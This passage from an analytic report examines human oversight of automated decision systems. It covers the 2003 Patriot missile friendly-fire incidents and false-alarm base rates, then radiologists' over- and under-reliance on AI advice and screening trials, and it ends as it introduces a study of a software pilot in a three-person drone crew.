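The control logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where objects are much easier to confuse, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, official guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for people to take part in each step. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode was nearly all or nothing. Once the crew switched it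 on, they had few chances to influence the computer's reasoning.

### The Tornado, 23 March

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, killing both men in the Tornado.

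The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria, so an operator who took the missing reply as confirmation of the missile symbol would have been counting the same evidence twice.

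The Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder was faulty. Ground staff had tested it before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The board concluded that the most likely cause was a type of power failure that the cockpit did not always display. There was a procedure for flying home without IFF, but a crew had to know about the fault to use it.

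The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew contacted battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered in any mode.

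The ministry's summary gives the crew about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, such as the first sight of the track and its classification as a missile, but neither document explains the difference. The difference matters because the board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. A crew with a minute could realistically have waited for part of it, but hardly anyone would have waited with ten seconds left and a missile apparently on its way.

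### The F-16, 24 March

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot damaged the radar with an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon for which the first battery had mistaken the Tornado. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* cites Central Command as saying there were no reported American casualties.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that the battery's crew had left the system on automatic so that they could take cover, and that the radar wrongly identified the F-16 as hostile. If so, nobody was at the screen to question the identification. The F-16's pilot knew that a radar had locked on to him but believed that it belonged to an enemy missile system. A history quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* describes earlier scares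 in which other aircrews made frantic calls to radar planes to get a Patriot to break its lock. The published accounts do not record how long this pilot had or whether he tried to call anyone.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but not shoot at it.

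Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account of what happened next. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the battalion command post also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same real missile.

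The batteries were using the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was not an independent check.

According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare for the missile that the team wrongly believed was incoming, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and only the standby setting prevented a launch. Either he did not know this or he forgot it under pressure. As soon as a launcher became ready, the system fired and killed Lieutenant Nathan White.

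Riggs, citing unnamed Army sources, reports that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery. The crew had seconds, and the missiles launched before anyone could check the track's speed. About 100 miles south, the crew of another battery saw the second F/A-18's symbol change to a missile symbol. Its officers had more time, examined the flight data and held their fire despite orders to launch.

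Some people already knew that Patriot could show missiles that did not exist. A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the war, but nobody told the units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines. The battalion that later shot White down had the same problem in Kuwait before the invasion. Riggs, who was travelling with the battalion, watched its soldiers struggle to tell false tracks from real ones. He once saw an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly fired at a Navy F/A-18. Riggs's sources said the symbol on 2 April did not look like any false track seen before. Nobody warned pilots that the radars were displaying friendly aircraft as missiles.

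The accounts disagree about what the radars detected on 2 April. According to Central Command's summary, the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference created a track where there was nothing, and that the Patriot missile, searching for its target with its own seeker, found the F/A-18 nearby. The battalion's data recorders were not working, according to Riggs, so investigators may never settle the question. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile. Hawley considers that criticism hindsight, and Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

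### Three shortfalls and 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot a substantial success against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Board could not establish the exact causes of the three friendly-fire incidents, but it identified three shortfalls.

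The first problem was combat identification. Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. The second problem was situational awareness between units. Patriot, radar planes and Navy ships lacked the links and information architecture to routinely exchange data and match their tracks, though people assumed they did so. A battery could be "very much alone," and even its closest connection, to its own battalion headquarters, was sometimes weak.

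The third shortfall was the system's operating philosophy and the displays and software that implemented it. Patriot was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust it, an approach that would suit a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles among about 41,000 coalition flights, which the Board rounds to 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile.

With so many more friendly flights than enemy missiles, even very accurate software produces mostly false alarms. Let *M* be the number of enemy missiles, *N* the number of friendly flights, *h* the probability that the system raises an alarm for a real missile, and *f* the probability that it raises one during a friendly flight. The share of alarms that are real is *hM*/(*hM* + *fN*). The table uses the Board's counts, *M* = 9 and *N* = 41,000, and assumes that the system never misses a real missile (*h* = 1).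 The values of *f* are illustrative.

| False-alarm rate per friendly flight (*f*) | Expected false alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 96% |

In the second row, the software handles 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly, yet more than four in five of its alarms are false. Several batteries may also track the same aircraft, which gives the system more chances to be wrong. With 60 Patriot units in the theatre and 41,000 flights, there were at most about 2.5 million pairings of a unit with a flight. The real number was lower because no unit saw every flight, but at that maximum, an error rate of one in a million would still produce two or three false alarms.

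Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. But American units made only 11 engagements, so 18 per cent of them were against friendly aircraft. A commander who had heard only the rate per flight would trust the system far more than one who had heard the rate per engagement, which is closer to what an operator needs to know when a missile symbol appears.

The odds also varied with place and time. Before the war, intelligence officers had told the battalion to expect heavy missile attacks in the area where White was later shot down, which made a missile symbol more believable there. Operators could have allowed for the general rarity of missiles only if someone had taught them about it. The British board found that training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms.

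### Hawley's case against "undisciplined automation"

In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence described the out-of-the-loop problem when he asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Hawley traces the shoot-downs to decisions made long before the war. He uses the term "undisciplined automation" for a design process in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. On his account, Patriot's developers gave little attention to what those tasks were, whether anyone could perform them, how to train people for them, or how the arrangement would affect the combined reliability of the crew and computer. As the Army added functions over some 25 years, operators became supervisors of an automatic process, but the Army still trained them largely as equipment operators.

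Supervisors need some idea of when the machine is likely to be wrong. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but operator training and battle procedures did not reflect this. After the apparent success of 1991, the Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. It drilled them in routines and often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

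Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, add a reason why more practice may not be enough. Crews can rehearse known faults in simulators, but the cases where a supervisor is most needed include faults nobody has foreseen. Before the war, Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait could not get Patriot to reproduce even the false tracks, a known fault, for practice.

Hawley had a stake in this explanation because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. But he also criticises his own profession. He reviewed about 20 years of human-factors assessments of Patriot and found that they concentrated on matters such as controls and display symbols, and never discussed the loss of effective human control.

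### The case for blaming the identification equipment

Central Command gave a simpler explanation of the Tornado's loss. Its officials said that the failed transponder caused Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the Patriot crew followed the rules and were not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, electronic identification was unreliable, partly because too many requests at once could overload aircraft transponders.

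The transponder fault was probably necessary for the Tornado shoot-down, but it was not sufficient. The British board listed it among eight contributory factors, and tighter criteria or a longer wait before firing might have saved the aircraft even with the transponder dead. Exercises had already shown that IFF often failed, so some friendly aircraft were bound to give no reply, which the design treated as a sign of hostility.

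The equipment explanation is weaker for the F/A-18. Central Command did not report a transponder failure in its published account. If Hawley is right that the track came from interference, there was no aircraft there to reply, and better transponders alone would not have removed the false missile track. Someone could still have checked the track's speed or understood what readying the launchers would do.

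Hawley's explanation therefore covers more of what happened, but it is harder to prove. Nobody has shown that better-trained crews would have held their fire in the same few seconds. The closest comparison is the battery that spared the second F/A-18, but it had more time as well as better judgement. Riggs also reports that the day after the shoot-down of White's aircraft, the battery responsible saw 15 missile symbols at once while out of contact with its command post, and did not fire. Its officers had the authority to shoot but no longer trusted the system, presumably because of the previous night rather than a new training course.

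### Remedies and what the follow-up found

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. The restriction was still broadly in place in 2017.

The British recommended a two-way IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. Both measures would alert the crew to a hidden fault so that they could report it.

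The Army also replaced the improvised use of standby. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly consent before Patriot engages a track. This prevents an order to prepare from becoming an order to fire, but it doesn't give operators any better evidence for deciding whether to consent.

The Army tried a larger command post at battalion level, modelled on the combat information centres of Navy cruisers, along with new software. Hawley's team observed the operational test in 2006. Friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost or wrongly matched tracks, were still far too frequent. Hawley himself notes that the results cannot separate the faults of the new software from those of its users, because the test crews were poorly trained. The request to release the software nevertheless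 described the system as sound and mostly ignored the human problems.

Training changed less than equipment. Hawley's team successfully demonstrated courses built around difficult cases and expert coaching. Units could then buy the extra simulators, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. In 2017 Hawley credited the Army with accepting that Patriot can be wrong and with teaching operators to question its classifications. But courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script.

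The Navy later had a comparable accident on a ship with the kind of command centre that the Army had copied, so a better-equipped command centre evidently does not guarantee that someone will challenge a wrong classification. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship had misidentified it as an anti-ship cruise missile, after months of missile attacks by the Houthis in Yemen. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed a lack of joint training with the rest of the carrier group, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group.

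### How far the case applies to learning systems

The false-alarm arithmetic applies to any classifier, whether programmers write its rules or it learns them from examples. In both cases, agreement between copies of one system is weak evidence. Hawley also expects the supervisor's difficulties to carry over. He notes that developers had long proposed more artificial intelligence to fix Patriot's classification errors, while the reliability of crew and computer together remained poor.

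Fixing the errors may be harder in a learning system. The British board could read Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, see that they were too broad and recommend narrower ones. A neural network usually has no such list, so its developers have to find the pattern of mistakes by testing, retrain the network and check for new mistakes. They could train it on the false tracks from Jordan and Kuwait so that it did not repeat them, but only if someone had recorded the tracks, labelled them correctly and sent them to the developers. In 2003 the recorders were broken and the warning from Jordan had not reached the batteries in Kuwait.

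## Radiologists reading scans with AI advice

Radiology is a good place to study the decide stage, in which someone who has already looked at the evidence decides how much a machine's answer should change their own. Researchers cannot rerun the night of 2 April 2003 with a better-trained Patriot crew, but they can give a radiologist the same scan twice, once with a computer's opinion and once without, or give her an opinion they know is false.

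A radiologist reading a scan with AI advice can make two opposite mistakes. She can follow wrong advice out of automation bias, or discard right advice, which some economists call automation neglect. In 2024 five radiology societies warned of both in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. A radiologist who ignores all the advice avoids the first mistake but makes the second, and one who follows all of it does the reverse. Avoiding both is harder because it requires calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system only when it is likely to be right.

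### Readers who followed wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI system. The system was simulated, so the researchers could decide when it would be wrong. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

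| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were right on 28 of the 40 test mammograms, or 70 per cent. If the rates in the table hold across those 40, an inexperienced reader would rate about 62 per cent correctly and a very experienced reader about 71 per cent. Copying every suggestion would therefore have improved the inexperienced readers' results and left the very experienced readers' results about the same.

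The gap between the two columns overstates the harm of wrong advice, though. Every reader had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the columns compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. Part of the gap may come from right suggestions raising the figures in the first column, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions could also have been harder to read. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from October 2026, adds that the experiment measured how readers respond to purported advice, so its figures do not carry over directly to a deployed tool.

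*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a later experiment, does include an unaided comparison. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. Some markings were false alarms, such as one on a harmless widening where an artery branches off. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false alarms unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

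With only 30 readings per group, these results do not show that experts are immune, and the experts in Dratsch's study clearly were not. The form of the advice may matter, because an expert can look at a marked artery and dismiss the alarm if she recognises the widening as harmless, but a category for a whole mammogram does not point her to anything specific to inspect.

Keeping such software away from beginners would deny it to the readers with the most to gain. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) cites a Taiwanese study in which AI improved the most junior readers' performance most, and concludes that the people who gain most are also the most at risk. In the 2026 paper's own results, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of collapsed lung, so experienced doctors also missed things the software could help them find.

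AI advice can change radiologists' confidence as well as their answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists gave their reasons for revising an assessment after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A trainee who becomes more confident for this reason may not have looked at the image again.

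### Readers who discarded right advice

The main evidence of the opposite mistake comes from an experiment whose results first circulated in 2023. The latest version of the paper is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each possible finding.

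CheXpert used only the image. A radiologist normally also has the clinical history, which means the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. A cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, the patch is likely to be pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. The radiologist and the AI could therefore each contribute to the diagnosis.

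The researchers gave radiologists the X-ray alone, or added AI predictions, the patient's history, or both. Most of the radiologists (159) saw different patients under each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier advice. The last 35 read 50 patients' X-rays without AI and then again with it.

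Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience. The findings held up under other standards, including one that used only cases on which the panel's judgement was clear.

By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's unaided answer with the AI's prediction was more accurate than 86 per cent of them. The radiologists' answers and the AI's predictions therefore each contained some information that the other lacked.

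The radiologists did not achieve that gain. Seeing the AI's prediction shrank the average gap between their probability and the AI's by 18.3 per cent, but it did not significantly change their distance from the specialists' standard. Seeing the clinical history did reduce that distance, by 4.0 per cent. Readers also took about 4 per cent longer with the AI.

Gains and losses roughly cancelled in the average. Radiologists improved with AI advice when the AI's probability for a condition was near zero, or when they were unsure themselves. They got worse when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range, or when they were already confident, and usually right, that nothing was there.

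Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how people combine evidence. In odds, it reads:

reader's final odds = (odds from her own reading)^*d* × (factor supplied by the AI)^*b*

A reader who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1 and the right factor for the AI. In the best-fitting version, the estimates are *d* = 0.88 and *b* = 0.26, so readers kept most of the weight of their own evidence and gave very little weight to the AI's. An AI result that should have multiplied their odds by 4 would have multiplied them by only 4^0.26, or about 1.4. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a newer experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also finds automation neglect.

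Dratsch's readers gave false advice too much weight, and Agarwal's gave good advice too little. This could be because Dratsch's readers received a finished answer from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, while Agarwal's received a list of probabilities. Neither experiment is enough to conclude that radiologists in general trust AI too much or too little.

### One shadow counted twice

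Some radiologists in Agarwal's study ended up further from the truth after seeing the AI's advice. Giving the advice too little weight cannot fully explain this, because a reader who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the truth. The researchers attribute it to a second mistake, treating the AI's opinion as separate evidence when it comes partly from the same features of the same image.

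Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow in 80 of the 100 sick patients and in 180 of the 900 healthy ones. The shadow is four times as common among the sick (80 per cent against 20 per cent), so finding it raises the odds fourfold to 4 to 9, a probability of 31 per cent. Now suppose that an AI that flags the same proportions of sick and healthy patients also flags this patient.

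| Evidence | Sick patients | Healthy patients | Odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The radiologist sees the shadow | 80 | 180 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| The AI agrees, using independent evidence | 64 | 36 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| The AI agrees, using the same shadow | 72 | 108 | 6 to 9 | 40% |

In the second row, the AI flags 80 per cent of the sick patients with a shadow and 20 per cent of the healthy ones, just as it would if there were no shadow. Its agreement multiplies the odds by 4 again. In the third row, the AI reacts to the shadow, so it flags most patients with one, sick (90 per cent) or healthy (60 per cent). Its agreement multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A radiologist who mistakes this for independent confirmation will believe that the probability of disease is 64 per cent when it is 40.

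The radiologist could not tell the two versions apart by the AI's accuracy, because in both it flags 80 of the 100 sick patients and 180 of the 900 healthy ones. She needs to know how often it is wrong about the same patients as she is. The AI's disagreement is equally informative in both versions, because the probability that a patient with a shadow is sick falls to 10 per cent if the AI does not flag them.

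Underweighting the AI can partly make up for double-counting it. A reader with *b* = 0.26 who wrongly treats the AI's agreement as independent multiplies her odds by about 1.4, close to the correct 1.5 for when both rely on the same shadow. Leaving aside the small discount on her own evidence, she reaches 39 per cent when she should reach 40. But if the AI has independent evidence, she still reaches 39 per cent when she should reach 64.

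The two mistakes no longer offset each other when the AI's prediction is in the middle of the range. Suppose the AI gives a 30 per cent chance of a disease that one patient in ten has. Taken alone, that prediction is a reason for more concern. But the radiologist has already seen the shadow, and if the AI usually gives 60 per cent to patients with such shadows, 30 per cent should lower her estimate. Agarwal and colleagues found this error in their data. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, whereas a correct calculation would have lowered them.

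The researchers did not register this analysis in advance, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the simple comparison of readers with and without AI. But it accounts for the harm from uncertain predictions, which neglect alone cannot. The researchers conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction, unless training can correct these mistakes.

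### Knowing when the advice is wrong

Agarwal's participants had some idea of how good the AI was from the test results and 50 worked examples they had received. Only 16 per cent of those who answered a final survey thought it inaccurate. However, an average accuracy figure does not show which cases the AI gets wrong.

Take an AI that is right on 90 per cent of scans and a radiologist who is right on 80 per cent. If she knows only those two figures, her best policy is to accept every answer, and the pair will be right 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose the AI's errors all occur on images from portable machines, which make up a fifth of the scans. It is right on half of those and on all the others. If she knows this, she can use her own judgement on the portable images and accept the AI's answer elsewhere, and the pair will be right on 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 96 per cent. Neither of them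 has become more accurate. (These figures are illustrative.)

Human-AI combinations can outperform both members, but research up to 2023 rarely found this in decision tasks. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared each combination with whichever member did better alone. They measured the difference using Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference in average performance by the spread of the results. This puts studies of different tasks, such as diagnosing patients and judging hotel reviews, on the same scale.

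| Comparison | Pooled effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – human better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. It did worse at choosing among fixed options, as in most diagnosis, than at creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image. This difference is statistically significant, but the 34 results on creation tasks are too few to establish that the combination outperforms the better of the two there.

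The last two rows fit the argument about knowing when to rely on advice. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. For classifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. They hypothesize that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average across the experiments.

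More than 95 per cent of the systems studied left the final decision to a person who had received the AI's input, so the result mostly applies to that arrangement. The experiments also varied greatly, and all predate the current generation of AI models. The comparison is also slightly unfair to human-AI combinations. In a small experiment, luck helps decide whether the person or the AI scores higher, so the higher score tends to overstate that member's ability.

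How well radiologists judge their own accuracy may matter as much as how well they judge the AI's. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data on Agarwal's 227 radiologists, this time covering 15 findings. Average accuracy was 90.09 per cent without AI and 90.61 per cent with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their results more closely gained more from AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of difference. Less accurate radiologists also gained more, because they had more errors to correct. These are associations, and the one between well-matched confidence and larger gains was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

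Experiments last a few hours or sessions, but radiologists may learn more about a tool over years of use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the software's alerts at first and 12 per cent by the second year. Some still rejected half of the alerts, while others accepted nearly all.

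The fall in rejection rates could mean that doctors had learned to trust a good tool or that they had stopped checking it. Telling which would require an independent record of which alerts were correct. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but it is a crude measure of individual diagnostic errors.

### Why screening trials look better

The largest test of AI in cancer screening, the Swedish MASAI trial, had a much more encouraging result. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently, or to screening with AI support. The software flagged higher-risk images for extra scrutiny and allowed one radiologist instead of two to read lower-risk ones, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*.

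In a mammography trial, screening found 338 cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 in the standard screening group, with similar rates of false alarms, according to Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*. The trial's interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

The full results, published in January 2026, added interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment and which include those that screening missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. News reports called this a 12 per cent reduction, but HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 for the ratio between the groups, so the true effect could be anything from a 35 per cent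 fall to an 18 per cent rise. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure, which is valuable given the saving in work, but it did not show that AI-supported screening was better.

Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, mostly because screening found more cancers. If the number of interval cancers, those found between screenings, had stayed at 93, the 338 cancers found at screening would still have given a sensitivity of 338/431, or 78 per cent. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up is needed to show how many women benefited.

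Even on this cautious reading, radiologists worked well with AI in Sweden, and the experiments don't contradict that. Dratsch's experiment measured the effect of wrong advice, while a trial measures the average effect of all the advice given on women's scans. Let *e* be the share of cases with wrong advice, *g* the accuracy gained when advice is right and *l* the accuracy lost when it is wrong. The net effect is (1 − *e*)*g* − *el*. If, for illustration, *g* is 3 percentage points and *l* is 40, radiologists lose about 10 points on average when 30 per cent of the advice is wrong, as in Dratsch's test set, and gain about 2 points when 2 per cent is wrong. They break even when *e* is *g*/(*g* + *l*), or 7 per cent. Strong automation bias can therefore coexist with a worthwhile average improvement, though patients whose scans receive wrong advice are still worse off.

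Experiments also tend to include a far higher proportion of disease than screening clinics see. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer to study how high prevalence affects readers. In MASAI's AI group, by contrast, about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer that screening found or that appeared before the next round.

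The division of labour also differed. Much of the software's role in Sweden was to select which scans a second radiologist should read. That can help even if radiologists don't know how to weigh a probability against their own impression. Agarwal's readers had to do this weighing for each patient, and did it badly. MASAI cannot show how much of its benefit came from sorting and how much from advice, because every woman in the AI group received both. It also had no group screened by AI alone, so it could test whether radiologists with AI support outperform radiologists without it, but not whether they outperform AI alone.

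Other screening programmes have used AI as a separate reader. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) summarises the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI replaced the second radiologist. Cancer detection held steady with half as many independent human reads, but arbitration, in which radiologists settle a disagreement between the two reads, rose by 38 per cent. The extra arbitration adds work, but it also exposes disagreements that one person might otherwise resolve alone.

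In the 2026 study's own experiment, the AI read each scan first and a human read it second. Final accuracy was lower than with two humans (80.8 against 85.0 per cent), because at the chosen threshold the AI flagged too many healthy women as suspicious. Yet when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from the AI rather than from a colleague. The same readers who accepted some of the AI's errors also dismissed a few cancers it had correctly flagged.

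In an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the physician Eric Topol argue that AI and radiologists should have clearly separate roles instead of working on every image together. MASAI gives this idea some support, but it tested one AI system in one country, with one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. England has begun a larger trial, which will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

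### Whether readers lose their skill

A radiologist who relies on good software for years might become worse at reading scans without it, and a trainee might never learn to read them well unaided. To find out, researchers would have to compare radiologists' unaided readings after long use of the software with their readings from before they had it, or with the readings of colleagues who never had it. Neither the MASAI results nor the embolism study includes such a comparison.

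In Agarwal's repeated sessions, readers moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but seeing a prediction in an earlier session had no detectable effect on their later unaided answers. This supports the experiment's design but provides little evidence about skill, which would probably fade over months or years of ordinary work. The falling rejection rate in the embolism study could reflect fading skill or deserved trust.

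If skill does decline, the loss would be greater than the drop in the radiologist's own score suggests. A trainee who learns what a tumour looks like partly from the software's markings may also learn to miss what the software misses. Her agreement with it would then be even weaker evidence that a reading is correct than in the shared-shadow example. Recording her opinion before she sees the AI's, a common proposal against automation bias, would not make her errors independent of the software's.

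## Drone crews and office teams with a machine member

Drone crews and office teams work together for longer than a radiologist who gets one opinion on one image and then decides, so their members have to keep telling one another what has changed. A drone crew may have a minute to pass on a warning, while an office team can work from the same plan for months. In both, a machine can do its own job competently and still leave the rest of the team uninformed.

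### A software pilot in a crew of three

Nancy Cooke, who studies teamwork, has long used a simulator in Arizona in which a crew of three flies a drone past a series of targets and photographs each one. The navigator plans the route and knows its speed and altitude limits. The pilot flies the drone. The photographer works the camera and needs a certain speed and altitude for a good picture. Each sees different information on screen, so they depend on text chat for the rest.

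At each target, the crew has to do three things in order. The navigator tells the pilot what is coming, the pilot and photographer agree on a speed and altitude, and the photographer reports that the picture is good. If these happen at times *I*, *N* and *F*, the researchers score the crew's coordination as

κ = (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*)

Suppose the pilot and photographer negotiate at minute 4 and the photographer reports a good picture at minute 6. If the navigator sent her information at minute 2, κ is 4/2, or 2. If she sent it at minute 5, κ is 1/2. A score above 1 means the information arrived before the negotiation that depended on it.

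*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes teams in which software replaced the pilot. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the software on ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and attention. The software had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, but it still had trouble with the range of ordinary language people use in chat, so the researchers gave its human teammates templates for writing to it.

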